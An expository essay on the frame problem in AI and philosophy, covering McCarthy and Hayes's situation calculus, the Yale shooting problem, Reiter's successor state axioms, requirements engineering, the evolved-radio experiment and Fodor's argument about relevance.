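# The frame problem and whether a designer can list every relevant feature of an open environment

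## What a model of an environment leaves out

The frame problem is a problem in artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed it in 1969 as a logic puzzle about how to state what an action changes without also stating everything it leaves unchanged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, philosophers later broadened it to ask how anyone can decide on the basis of what matters without first going through everything that doesn't. Engineers who build or test a machine that acts face the same difficulty, because they work from a description of its surroundings that omits some features, and some of those may matter.

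A clear example is the experiment described in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002), which tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate. Layzell had built a board on which a computer could wire ten transistors together by setting electronic switches. A genetic algorithm (a program that keeps the better-scoring candidates of each generation and recombines them) generated the wirings, the board turned each one into a real circuit, and instruments scored the output. The target was a 25 kHz oscillation without capacitors, which normally set the timing. Transistors wired at random almost never oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded a large output, even if it was only noise, to give the search something to start from.

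Ten of the twenty runs produced true oscillators, within 1 percent of the target. But an oscilloscope showed that some circuits that scored well did not oscillate stably. They produced a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency jumped about. Bird and Layzell suggest that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The waves held steady for the two milliseconds each measurement took, which was long enough for the circuits to score well. The printed tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

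The experimenters had thought about interference. British mains wiring hums at 50 Hz, so they gave no credit for any frequency of 60 Hz or less. They had also put a converter between the board and the computer to prevent aliasing, an error in which slow sampling disguises a fast signal as a slower one. But they had not allowed for radio, or for circuit-board tracks acting as an aerial. The circuit board and the computer running the experiment were both familiar objects, but the experimenters had missed a causal link between them.

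Other circuits depended on equipment outside the circuit. Some in Layzell's earlier experiments worked only while the oscilloscope stayed connected, because they used it as a path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby workbench was disconnected from the mains. Even a simulation that included all the stray capacitance the experimenters expected to find in the physical circuit failed to oscillate, so it did not explain how the successful oscillators worked.

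### The terms, and a robot that fetches a cup

An environment is the surroundings in which an agent acts. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) treats it as a set of possible states, and *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) adds the actions open to the agent, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a rule for what the agent then observes. Whoever writes such a definition has already chosen what to include. The designer's model is the set of assumptions about an environment that its designer or evaluator relies on, written down or not. The implementation is the environment as actually built or found, including everything that the agent can affect or that can affect the agent. In the oscillator experiment, both included the mains hum, but only the implementation included the radio waves.

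A feature is any property, object, causal link or possible action that can differ between two states of an environment. It is relevant if its presence or value changes which action is best, or how bad the outcome is, for a given agent and goal. An unmodeled feature is one that the implementation has and the designer's model omits or gets wrong. Relevance depends on the goal as much as on the environment. The radio waves in the laboratory were relevant because amplified noise raised the score, and they might have been irrelevant under a score that ignored noise.

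A sandbox is a closed environment for training or testing, meant to limit what an agent can reach. That limit is part of the designer's model, and the implementation may not enforce it. In an open environment, such as a street or a family kitchen, the designer has not fixed the objects, actors and possible events in advance.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that has to take a teacup from a cupboard. Suppose its designer lists the cup, the cupboard and the robot's arm, but omits a spoon lying in the cup. When the arm lifts the cup, the spoon moves with it, and if the arm tilts the cup on the way to the table, the spoon falls out.

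The model gap, the difference between the designer's model and the implementation, can be measured in at least three ways, which can give different results. The gap is enormous when measured by the number of omitted features, since the designer also left out the color of the shelf and the date. It may be tiny when measured by how often the omissions matter, if spoons rarely lie in cups. When it is measured by the loss the omissions cause, its size depends on what the spoon lands on.

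### Assumptions, specification, requirement

Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system has to achieve, has a compact way of locating such errors. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed it in the 1990s, and Zave describes their 1997 paper, *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*, as its mature form. It uses three sets of statements. The requirement R says what people want to be true in the world. The specification S says how the machine is to behave at the points where it touches the world. The domain assumptions K say what is true of the world whatever the machine does. The designer's task is to find an S such that

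K, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows logically from K and S together.

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, work this through for a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo (they write E where later work has K). One requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The machine can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier, but it cannot detect entries or make anybody pay. The designer therefore has to rely on facts about the environment. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so entries never exceed pushes, and the machine only has to keep pushes from exceeding coins. It can do this because a locked barrier cannot be pushed and hydraulic damping puts at least 760 milliseconds between pushes (750 from push to entry, and 10 more before the next push). The machine meets the requirement if it locks the barrier within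 760 milliseconds whenever the barrier is unlocked with no coin in credit.

That proof holds only if the turnstile behaves as described. Jackson and Zave note that seeing two pushes in a row would falsify the claim that pushes and entries alternate. They also admit that they do not know what the mechanism does if it receives two locking signals in a row. It might ignore the extra signal, or it might break. They leave this behavior undescribed and require the machine to alternate its signals, so that the case never comes up. This is a neat solution, but it works only when the designer knows about the gap and the machine controls that side of the interface.

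In this scheme, a model gap is a false or missing member of K. If K, S ⊢ R is a valid deduction, every member of K is true and the machine meets S, then R holds, whatever else the world contains. K does not have to be complete, because further truths cannot invalidate the deduction. An omission causes harm in two cases. In the first, the argument relies on an assumption nobody wrote down, and a careful check of the proof will expose it. In the second, the omitted fact makes a statement in K false, and R fails even though the proof is valid.

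The spoon can do its harm in the second of these ways. Let R say that the cup ends up on the table and everything else stays where it was. The designer gets there by assuming that lifting the cup moves the cup and nothing else. That is one short sentence, but it is a sentence about everything in the cupboard, and to vouch for it the designer needs to know what is in the cupboard. The complete list, which the logic seemed to make unnecessary, comes back as the evidence for a sweeping assumption. (If R says only that the cup ends up on the table, the robot satisfies it with the spoon on the floor. The omission is then in R, and no amount of work on K will reveal it.)

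Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives two examples of assumptions that leave out a relevant feature of the environment. In the first, a car releases its handbrake automatically when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens if and only if the driver has pressed the accelerator. Air conditioning also raises engine speed, so on a hot day the brake may release when the driver hasn't pressed the accelerator. A handbrake designer would probably not think to list the air conditioner as relevant. In the second, an Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in the rain. Its braking logic may have relied on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway, which is false when the plane is skimming on water.

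The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a set of definitions taken from the 1997 paper, defines the environment as the portion of the real world relevant to the project. Someone must therefore decide what is relevant before adding anything to K. The scheme shows where an omission causes harm, but it includes no procedure for finding omissions.

### The scheme applied to AI in 2026

Several 2026 papers extend the scheme to systems that learn or that act through software tools. In *Agentic Problem Frames*, Park (2026) argues that for agents built on large language models, neither S nor K can stay as the designer left it. The agent should act, check what happened, and add only confirmed results to K. This avoids the common false assumption that a command that went through has had its effect. After calling a booking service, for example, the agent should wait for a confirmation email or a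 status message before assuming that the traveler has a ticket.

Park goes further and holds that repeated rounds of checking converge on R. Two worked cases, business travel and the supervision of industrial equipment, illustrate the method but do not measure how well it works. Convergence also requires that the checks cover the right things. An agent that confirms every ticket will miss an expired passport unless someone thought to include passports in the checks.

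In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) search for false assumptions by testing an automated braking system in a driving simulator. A program generates scenarios from a grammar of pedestrian sizes, crossing directions, clothing and weather, and looks for those in which the car fails to brake. It found failures with children, with people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather. Each failure can be repaired by changing the machine, the requirement or the written assumptions. They treat extreme fog as a sign that the assumptions needed tighter limits. Tightening them makes the safety argument sound again, but it helps only if something keeps the car off foggy roads. They explicitly make no claim of completeness. Their search covers only the attributes that the grammar names, though a failure can prompt someone to add another.

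*4D-ARE* (2026) objects that the established methods for specifying software goals were designed for deterministic programs, whereas agents built on language models are probabilistic and take their instructions as prompts. This is a fair complaint about S. If the machine meets its specification only most of the time, the deduction yields R only most of the time. The complaint doesn't affect K, because a spoon in a cup is just as much of a problem for a predictable robot.

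Stronger proof does not close the gap either. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) presents machine-checked theorems about how guarantees for single components combine into guarantees for a whole system, including teams of AI agents. Such a proof covers the properties in the specification, under the stated assumptions. A separate proof is needed to show that the deployed system and its outside effects match the model.

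### What the designer omits and what the agent believes

An agent may have its own picture of its surroundings, which can be wrong where the designer's is right, or the reverse. Suppose the cup robot stores its beliefs as sentences in a database. If the designer gave it no way to represent spoons, it has no belief about the spoon, true or false. If the designer did provide for spoons but the camera is dirty, the robot may falsely record that the cup is empty. Or it may record the spoon correctly, carry the cup to the table, and fail to update the spoon's position, so that its own action makes a true belief false. A robot that learned to identify objects from photographs might recognize the spoon even though its designer never thought of spoons.

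The remedies differ. A cleaner camera cures the false belief and does nothing for a robot that cannot represent spoons.

An AI agent often also has a user whose instruction takes something for granted. In an example from *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, a user asks an agent to cancel the reservation under a certain name, and the agent's search returns two. The user assumed there was only one, and the agent has evidence that this is false. By the paper's standard, the agent may cancel once it has seen that only one reservation fits, or the user has said which one they meant, or it has disclosed the doubt while the cancellation can still be undone. An agent can therefore use its evidence to repair an omission in someone else's model.

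An unmodeled feature can matter even when an agent has no beliefs. The evolved circuits had no model of the laboratory. They amplified the signals that reached them, and the selection process kept them because their output scored well.

### Three claims about lists

People who say that nobody can list the features of an environment may mean that the list is infinite, that it is too long to write or use, or that nobody could know it was complete. An argument for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others.

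A short description can cover an enormous or even infinite number of cases. A cup can stand at infinitely many points on a shelf, and two coordinates are enough to specify any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called any particle a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge was switched on. Flipping the switch changes whether an astronomical number of particles are fridgeons, but one line of logic can record the change.

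A finite list can be too long to be practical. In the original frame problem, a designer with M actions and N properties would have to write almost M times N statements about what does not change. The number of possible states grows even faster. Thirty yes-or-no features fit on one page, but they make more than a billion possible states. Length is a practical problem that better notation or a faster computer can reduce.

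The cup, the cupboard, the arm and the spoon may be all that matters in this kitchen, but nobody can tell from the list that it is complete. *What can we expect from program verification?* (Jackson, 2006) illustrates this with an elevator. The elevator can lose power, a cable can break, the motor can overheat and fail, a floor sensor can jam, and the list of possible failures has no end. Jackson writes that reasoning about a physical world can reveal errors but never show that there are none. Even a full inventory of parts may not be enough. In another of Jackson's examples, a machine tool has two motors, both properly described, but starting them together under full load overloads the power supply.

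Bird and Layzell do not separate the claims when they argue that nobody can, in practice, simulate the evolution of new sensors. They write that an environment has infinitely many possible disturbances, that simulating more than a selection of them would take too much computing, and that experimenters include only what they think is relevant. The radio illustrates the last claim. The model could have covered the radio with one more line and almost no extra computing, but nobody knew that the line was missing.

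Jackson allows an exception for the inside of a computer, where formal reasoning is fully reliable because engineers designed the hardware to make it so. They hold groups of transistors to saturated high or low outputs, so a designer can treat them as logic gates and ignore the rest of the physics. Layzell's board lacked those constraints, and its transistors responded to their surroundings.

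## The frame problem in logic, and what its solution assumes

Saying that lifting a cup moves the cup and nothing else takes one short sentence in English, but it took a great many in the logic of the 1960s. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving, from sentences about the world, that a course of action would reach its goal. They separated the problem of finding a representation from which the right answer follows from the problem of finding a mechanism that reaches that answer. Their paper deals with the first, and the frame problem began as a problem about representation.

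### A telephone call that logic could not complete

Their notation is the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can describe one in full, so a program works with a few facts about a situation and derives others from them. A fluent is a property that can change from one situation to another, such as whether it is raining in a certain place. In the notation that later became standard, do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s.

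The problem arose in an example in which one person looks up another's number in the phone book and dials it. The premises include that the other person is at home, that the caller has a telephone before looking up the number, that looking up a listed number gives the caller the number, and that dialing the number of someone at home leads to a conversation. The premises do not prove that the conversation happens, because they do not rule out that looking up the number makes the caller's telephone disappear. McCarthy and Hayes completed the proof by adding to one premise that the caller keeps the telephone, and the other person stays at home, during the lookup. They admitted that this was ad hoc.

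The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a simpler case, with one rule for painting and one for moving:

After paint(x, c), the color of object x is c.

After move(x, p), object x is at place p.

Rules like these, which describe what an action changes, are effect axioms. Suppose object A is red and in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. It follows that A is in the garden, but not that it is still blue. The painting rule makes A blue right after the painting, but the moving rule covers only location, so a world in which moving A turns it green satisfies both rules. A conclusion follows only if it is true in every world that satisfies the premises, and "A is blue" is false in this one.

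To exclude the green world, the designer has to add a frame axiom, a formula stating that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged. The designer needs two here, one stating that moving a thing preserves its color and one stating that painting it preserves its position.

Two extra sentences are manageable, but the number grows quickly. A household robot with 20 actions and 50 fluents has 1,000 pairs of an action and a fluent. If each action changes two fluents, 40 of those pairs need an effect axiom and the other 960 need a frame axiom. Brachman and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, count about twice as many because they write separate axioms for a fluent that stays true and one that stays false. They point out that opening a door, making linguini and electing a new prime minister of Canada all leave an object's color unchanged, and each of these needs its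 own axiom. Someone has to think of all these axioms, and a program has to reason with them. If one is missing, a proof can fail, as it did in the phone call example.

### Exceptions nobody has listed yet

Instead of 960 such sentences, people seem to rely on a single rule of thumb, that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is some reason to think otherwise. This is called the common sense law of inertia, and the technical frame problem amounts to stating it in logic.

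When a program assigns a new value to one variable, the others keep theirs. McCarthy and Hayes suggested applying the same idea in logic by attaching a group of fluents to a "frame", describing each action by the fluents it changes, and presuming that the rest stay the same. The presumption is the hard part because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never takes away a conclusion. A presumption that holds "unless there is reason to think otherwise" needs a logic in which a new fact can cancel a conclusion that was reasonable without it.

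Suppose the designer writes that moving an object never changes its color, and later remembers that a robot could move an object into a pot of paint. Adding a sentence about paint pots would contradict the earlier sentence rather than create an exception to it, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. The designer could instead add "unless the destination is a pot of paint" to the original sentence, but then the robot must prove that the table is not a pot of paint before it can conclude anything about the color of what it puts there. The designer would also have to revise the sentence again for each further exception, such as a tub of bleach.

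McCarthy's remedy, in the 1980s, was circumscription. The law of inertia gets an escape clause:

Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → Holds(f, do(a, s))

If fluent f holds in situation s, and f is not abnormal with respect to action a in s, then f still holds after a. Circumscription adds an axiom that nothing is abnormal unless the other axioms require it to be. A model is any way the world could be that satisfies the axioms. A model is minimal if no other model has only a part of its abnormalities, and a conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal model. The designer who remembers the paint pot now adds one sentence declaring color abnormal with respect to moves into paint. The old conclusion about that move no longer follows, but the conclusions about other moves still do, so the designer can leave the list of exceptions open.

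McCarthy tried this on a world of blocks that could be moved and painted, hoping to show that moving a block does not change any colors. Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* recounts that the axioms had unintended minimal models, in which the colors or positions were wrong. A much smaller example, later known as the Yale shooting problem, made the reason clear.

### The gun that unloads itself

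*Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) gives an example with four axioms. First, a person (called Fred in later versions) is alive at the start. Second, a gun is loaded after anyone loads it. Third, shooting Fred with a loaded gun leaves him dead, and is abnormal with respect to his staying alive. Fourth, a fact persists through an event unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact. Someone then loads the gun, waits, and shoots. No axiom gives the waiting any effect.

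We expect Fred to die, and in one minimal model he does. We build this model by working forward from the start and assuming that everything is normal for as long as possible. After the loading, Fred is alive and the gun is loaded, and both facts persist through the wait. The shot then kills Fred, and the only abnormality is the one in the third axiom.

Hanks and McDermott then built another model by reasoning backward from the shooting. They assumed that nothing abnormal happens when the gun is fired, so Fred survives. The gun must therefore have been unloaded by then, since a loaded gun would have killed him. But it was loaded before the wait, so the fact that it was loaded must be abnormal with respect to waiting, which means that the gun became unloaded during the wait.

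This model also has only one abnormality, but a different one, so neither model's abnormalities are a subset of the other's. Every model has at least one, because the shot is abnormal if the gun is still loaded when fired, and the wait is abnormal if it isn't. Both models are therefore minimal. The axioms entail that Fred is alive up to the shot, but they don't determine whether he survives it.

Hanks and McDermott found the same result in two other logics of default reasoning, one by Raymond Reiter and one by McDermott and Jon Doyle, so the problem was not specific to circumscription. They discussed a repair by Yoav Shoham, which selects the models in which abnormalities come as late as possible. It gives the right answer for the gun. They objected that the answer now came entirely from the preference for late abnormalities, and the general-purpose logic contributed nothing. They also noticed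 that the preference is sometimes wrong. If several years pass between the wait and the shot, it is reasonable to think that the gun is no longer loaded. Reaching that conclusion requires knowledge about guns and the people who handle them, which minimizing abnormality cannot provide.

A simpler solution used a rule that Reiter had published in 1980 but hardly anybody had tried. Under this "frame default", if a property holds now, one may conclude that it will hold after an action, as long as assuming so contradicts nothing. Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott had not tested this rule. They had replaced circumscription with a default but kept the abnormality predicate.

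The second model also depended on an inference from Fred's survival back to an empty gun. A designer can instead write effects as one-way rules, which allow the inference from "a loaded gun goes off" to "Fred is dead" but not the reverse. Then nothing implies that the gun became unloaded, so by default it stays loaded and Fred dies. In 1987 researchers found that the programming language Prolog, which treats a statement as false when it fails to prove it, already used rules very like Reiter's defaults.

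### Reiter's closed list

Reiter's other solution, published in 1991, needs no defaults at all. For each fluent F, the designer gathers every condition under which an action makes F true into one formula, P, and every condition under which an action makes F false into another, N. The designer then assumes that these are all the ways F can change. If F went from false to true, P must have held, and if it went from true to false, N must have held. Given that no action does both at once, and that differently named actions are different actions, everything about how F changes fits into one successor state axiom. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, write it, apart from small changes in the symbols, as

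F(x, do(a, s)) ≡ P(x, a, s) ∨ (F(x, s) ∧ ¬N(x, a, s))

F holds after action a if and only if a made it true, or F held already and a did not make it false.

For the position of a cup, let At(x, p, s) mean that object x is at place p in situation s, and suppose that moving a thing is the only way to change where it is. Then

At(x, p, do(a, s)) ≡ a = move(x, p) ∨ (At(x, p, s) ∧ ¬∃q (a = move(x, q) ∧ q ≠ p))

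The cup is at p after an action if the action moved it to p, or if it was already there and the action did not move it elsewhere. Suppose the cup is on the shelf and the robot paints it. Painting does not move the cup, so it is still on the shelf. The same argument covers the robot's other eighteen actions, though none of them appears in the axiom.

The household robot now needs 50 successor state axioms, one for each fluent, and 20 precondition axioms, one for each action, to state when the robot can perform it. That makes 70 axioms, compared with 960 frame axioms alone before. It also needs about 210 axioms stating that painting is not moving, moving is not pouring and so on, but a program can generate these from the list of action names. Each successor state axiom is usually short, because its length depends on how many actions affect its fluent, and usually few do.

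Reiter's solution works in classical logic because it gives up open-ended exceptions. A successor state axiom contains "if and only if", so adding a newly discovered effect as a further sentence would contradict it. The designer has to replace the axiom with a longer one. In practice, the designer can maintain just the list of effects and have a program rebuild the axioms from it.

Brachman and Levesque acknowledge that the solution depends in part on a completeness assumption, which is that the designer has listed every way a fluent can change. In their example, the fluent is being broken. An object is broken after an action if it is fragile and the action was dropping it, if the action was a bomb exploding next to it, or if it was already broken and the action was not repairing it. Suppose pouring is among a robot's actions, but nobody thought of it as a way to break things. If the robot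 pours boiling water into a cold glass, the effect axioms alone don't determine whether the glass survives, but adding the completeness assumption implies that it does.

If the designer forgets an effect of an action, the assumption lets the system prove that the action has no such effect, in exactly the same way as it proves that opening a door does not break the glass. Brachman and Levesque rightly count it as an advantage of generating frame axioms by machine that none gets left out by accident, but each effect the designer accidentally leaves out produces a false frame axiom.

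The basic version of the calculus also restricts what can happen. Every change comes from a named action, so another person cannot take the cup while the robot is looking elsewhere. Two actions cannot happen at the same time, and no action can be continuous, such as filling a bathtub. Every action has a definite outcome, which excludes tossing a coin. Extensions deal with many of these limits, as Brachman and Levesque note, but someone still has to include the other person's actions in the model.

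A compact description does not guarantee quick reasoning. A program that tracks all 50 fluents through 100 actions by applying the axioms one by one must apply them 5,000 times. If each action changes two fluents, 4,800 of those applications only confirm that a fluent stayed the same. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, separates the problem of representing what stays the same, which successor state axioms solve, from the "inferential" frame problem of computing it. For the inferential problem, Thielscher proposes axioms that update the state as a whole, so that a program handles only the part that changes.

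### The spoon in the cup

The axiom for position gives the wrong answer about the spoon. Suppose the cup is on the shelf with the spoon in it, and the robot performs move(cup, table). This action is not move(spoon, anywhere), so the axiom implies that the spoon is still on the shelf. If the designer has also added the sensible law that whatever is in a cup is wherever the cup is, the theory contradicts itself, because the law implies that the spoon is now on the table and the axiom implies that it isn't.

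This is the ramification problem, the difficulty of representing all the indirect effects of an action. A designer who anticipates it can rewrite the axiom so that a thing also changes place when the robot moves something that contains it. The new clause is general, so it covers tea, sugar or an ant in the cup as well as a spoon, even if the designer thought of none of them. It does not cover a napkin caught on the handle, because the napkin is not in the cup.

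With longer chains of cause and effect, the designer has to follow each chain to its end and write the result into the axiom for every fluent along the way. This is a lot of work for a complicated device, and it defeats the purpose of building a system to do the reasoning.

The frame default handles indirect effects better. Lifschitz describes the RCS Advisor, a program written for the Reaction Control System, which maneuvered the Space Shuttle in space. The program checked whether the Shuttle could still carry out a maneuver when several parts of the system had failed. Its rules described how the system worked and gave the direct effect of flipping a switch, a change in the switch's position. The indirect effects followed from these rules. The default carried forward whatever no rule had changed, such as the value on a wire. Lifschitz explains that the programmers chose the default because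 Reiter's way of closing the list does not extend easily to indirect effects.

The Shuttle is a favorable case, though. Its control system was complicated, but engineers had designed it and could look up how its parts were connected, whereas no such record exists for the things in a cupboard.

### The rowboat and the broken telephone

Precondition axioms also rely on a completeness assumption. In one of Brachman and Levesque's examples, a robot can pick up an object if and only if it is holding nothing, the object is not too heavy, and the robot is next to it. By that axiom, an empty-handed robot next to a light cup can pick it up even if someone has glued the cup to the shelf.

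McCarthy's best-known example of this difficulty, called the qualification problem, is crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. It must not leak or be chained to a tree. However long the list of conditions gets, anyone who reads it can think of another, so a traveler who had to verify them all could never start crossing.

McCarthy and Hayes had already described the difficulty in 1969, when they listed seven ways the phone call could fail. Someone may have torn the page out of the phone book or inked out the number, or the phone company may have printed it wrong. The caller may be blind. The other person may have got a telephone too recently to be in the book, or may suddenly be incapacitated. The phone system may be out of order. They could have listed more, and they concluded that excluding each difficulty separately was impractical.

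McCarthy and Hayes sketched a remedy with a new operator, "normally". Calling someone who is at home normally leads to a conversation, so the caller may conclude that it probably will, as long as nothing on record conflicts with that. If the record includes the statement that the phone system is down and a rule that calls then fail, the caller withdraws the conclusion. McCarthy and Hayes considered attaching a probability to every sentence but decided against it, partly because people do not ordinarily have the information to assign the numbers. They warned that all this was tentative and might prove useless. Circumscription and default logic later made the idea precise.

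Defaults of this kind let a reasoner act. The caller can dial without first checking that the phone company made no misprint, and the traveler can row off without surveying the boat. But defaults cannot detect exceptions. If the phone system is down and the caller has no information about it, the default still applies. After the call fails, the caller can infer that something was abnormal, but not what. A list of known causes gives the caller somewhere to start, but it doesn't help if the actual cause is one the designer never thought of, such as the other person being in the bath.

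Default rules can leave a question open even when the relevant facts are all on record. Hanks and McDermott use the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not. Either default can apply, but applying one blocks the other, so the logic doesn't settle whether Nixon was a pacifist. They do not regard this as a fault in the logic, and it is hard to see what else the logic could do until someone finds out more about Nixon.

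### What has been solved

Murray Shanahan, who wrote a 1997 book on the frame problem and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on it, considers the technical problem "more-or-less solved". The judgment rests on work published between 1997 and 2015. By then logicians had several methods that were adequate for research in logic-based AI. By the entry's demanding standard, a full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects. Lifschitz's claim is narrower and concerns only Reiter's frame default, which looked unpromising in 1987 but by 2001 had efficient implementations and was part of the Shuttle software.

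These judgments seem right, and they concern reasoning within a fixed vocabulary. Before any of the methods can be used, someone has to name the actions and fluents and specify which actions affect which fluents. If the cup robot's designer has a word for one thing being in another but forgot that contents move with their container, adding one clause fixes the mistake. Without such a word, no axiom or default can express that the spoon is in the cup, so someone has to extend the language first.

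Layzell's circuit board shows how the completeness assumption can fail. A logician could have written a well-formed successor state axiom for each transistor's output in terms of the switches, the power supply and the neighboring transistors, with no term for radio waves. The completeness assumption would then have implied that nothing else could change the output, but several of the evolved circuits worked only because an unlisted cause changed it.

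A designer cannot practically avoid this by choosing a vocabulary that leaves nothing out. McCarthy and Hayes give the example of representing the world as a collection of particles with forces between each pair. They call this representation "metaphysically adequate" because the world could have that form without contradicting the facts of interest. But it cannot practically express that John is at home or that dogs chase cats, and nobody knows the positions of the particles anyway. Describing a person as a machine with a definite set of internal states is also impractical, since nobody knows a person well enough to list those states.

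A representation that people or robots can use has to describe the world using facts they can obtain, such as facts about cups, shelves and who is at home. The terms for these facts are coarse, and the designer has to choose them before knowing everything that will matter. (Fodor used this dependence on the choice of terms to object to the law of inertia itself.) The designer of a kitchen robot, for example, has to decide whether to include a term for a napkin caught on a handle, and Reiter's axioms don't help with that decision.

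## Deciding what is relevant

A robot with Reiter's axioms and a clause for things that move with their container can prove that a bomb on a wagon leaves the room when the wagon does. But the robot still has to identify this as something to prove. The philosopher Daniel Dennett told a story about this difficulty in his 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*.

A robot named R1 has to fend for itself. Its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb that will soon go off. R1 finds the room and the key, sees the battery on a wagon, and pulls the wagon out in time. But the bomb is also on the wagon, and it blows R1 up outside the room. R1 knew the bomb was on the wagon, but had only worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the battery along, not that it would bring the bomb too.

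The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans as well as the intended effects. It considers pulling out the wagon and proves that this will not change the color of the walls. It has started to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels when the bomb goes off. The designers next build R2D1, which identifies irrelevant implications and ignores them. It sits outside the room doing nothing. When the designers shout at it to act, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications and adding each irrelevant one it finds to a list of things to ignore, and the bomb goes off again.

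R1 checks too few consequences. R1D1 checks them in no useful order and has no rule for stopping. R2D1 has a standard of relevance, but it applies that standard to one implication at a time, so ignoring an implication takes as much work as considering it. All three robots have the bomb, the wagon and the battery in their models, so a longer list of features would not have saved any of them, and it would have given R1D1 and R2D1 even more to work through.

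### Defining relevance and keeping to it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates an epistemological problem from a computational one. The epistemological problem is how a set of sentences could capture relevance at all, when relevance changes with context and has no fixed limits. The computational problem is how a reasoner could confine its work to what is relevant and still finish in a reasonable time.

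Telling what is relevant and finishing in time are separate problems. With a computer a billion times faster, R1D1 might finish its deductions before the explosion, but it still couldn't tell that the bomb's position matters and the color of the walls doesn't. R2D1 might have a perfect standard of relevance and still run out of time.

Drew McDermott's "sleeping dog" strategy, which he described in 1987, addresses the computational problem. When the robot acts, the program changes the entries that its rules connect with the action and leaves the rest alone. The cup robot would update the position of the cup and the contents of the cupboard, and it would not look for a spoon, because its goal does not involve one. This takes little computation and usually gives the right answer. But R1 also left its entry for the bomb alone when it should have updated it. The strategy depends on someone choosing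 the right entries to update, and it gives the robot no way to tell whether it has updated enough of them. Jerry Fodor called the question of when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem".

### Fodor's argument from holism

Fodor thought that the difficulty was fatal to the idea that the mind is a computer of the classical kind, one that manipulates sentence-like symbols according to rules. His argument, which he developed between 1983 and 2008, goes roughly like this:

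1. Any belief may turn out to bear on any other.
2. How much a belief matters to a question depends on the whole system of beliefs.
3. A computation responds only to local properties of the symbols it works on, such as their form and arrangement.
4. So the reasoning by which people settle what to believe is not computation.

Fodor claimed that any belief may bear on any other, and he used science as his model. A discovery in botany could matter to astronomy if someone found the connection. He contrasted central reasoning, which can draw on any belief, with perception, which cannot. Two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions still look unequal after you have measured them, because your visual system does not use what you have just learned.

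Such a reasoner would not necessarily have to examine everything it believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, out of several billion, in a fraction of a second, because it has an index. The entry adds that this misses Fodor's point, since the mystery is how anyone works out that bananas and mandolins are the things to look up. This is right, but a few standard searches can still find much of what is relevant. If R1 had looked up whatever was on the object it was about to move, it would have found the bomb at once, though not the fact that the bomb's trigger was sensitive to squeaking wheels.

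Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson objected to using science as the model for everyday thinking. Scientists pool their evidence and may take years over a theory, whereas a listener understands a sentence almost immediately. On their account, a piece of information is more relevant the more it usefully changes what a person believes, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. A listener tries the easiest interpretation first and stops at the first one that is relevant enough. This gives the listener a rule for when to stop thinking, but following it means missing things whose importance takes effort to see.

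Fodor used a trip to Chicago to illustrate the dependence on the whole system. News that there will be no wind tomorrow upsets your plan if you are sailing there but not if you are driving. *Defeasible Decisions* (Loui 1989) gives a numerical example in which someone is choosing between renting an Alfa and an economy car, with a 40 percent chance that their department will pay for the Alfa. Counting the expense and the pleasure of driving it, the Alfa is worth 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−1) = 3.4. The economy car is worth 2, so the Alfa is the better choice. Then the person remembers that the department chairman would be annoyed, which lowers the Alfa's two values to 8 and −4. Its expected value falls to 0.8, making the economy car the better choice. The person could not have told from the first calculation that it left out the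 chairman's reaction.

Richard Samuels replied in 2010 that arguments of this type do not refute the computational theory. Some assume that people are much better at finding what is relevant than they are. Nobody has shown that people weigh each new belief against everything else they believe, and the person who forgot the chairman evidently did not. Others assume too narrow a view of what the theory allows. The premise about local properties seems open to this second complaint. Each step of a program may respond to only a few symbols, but a long series of steps can calculate a property of the whole collection. For example, a search engine can rank a page by links from all over the web, though each step only adds up a few numbers. The premise still raises a worry about computing time, because a robot cannot recalculate over everything it believes each time it moves.

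The usual proposal for limiting computation is a heuristic, a shortcut that considers only some of the available information. McDermott pointed out that people make mistakes too, as novice chess players do, and according to theories of bounded rationality, such shortcuts are reasonable for a reasoner with limited time. Fodor replied that using a heuristic requires deciding correctly which information to consider, which is the original problem. In a 2013 paper that distinguishes several versions of the frame problem, Sheldon Chow also argued that the heuristic proposals fail to address an important part of it.

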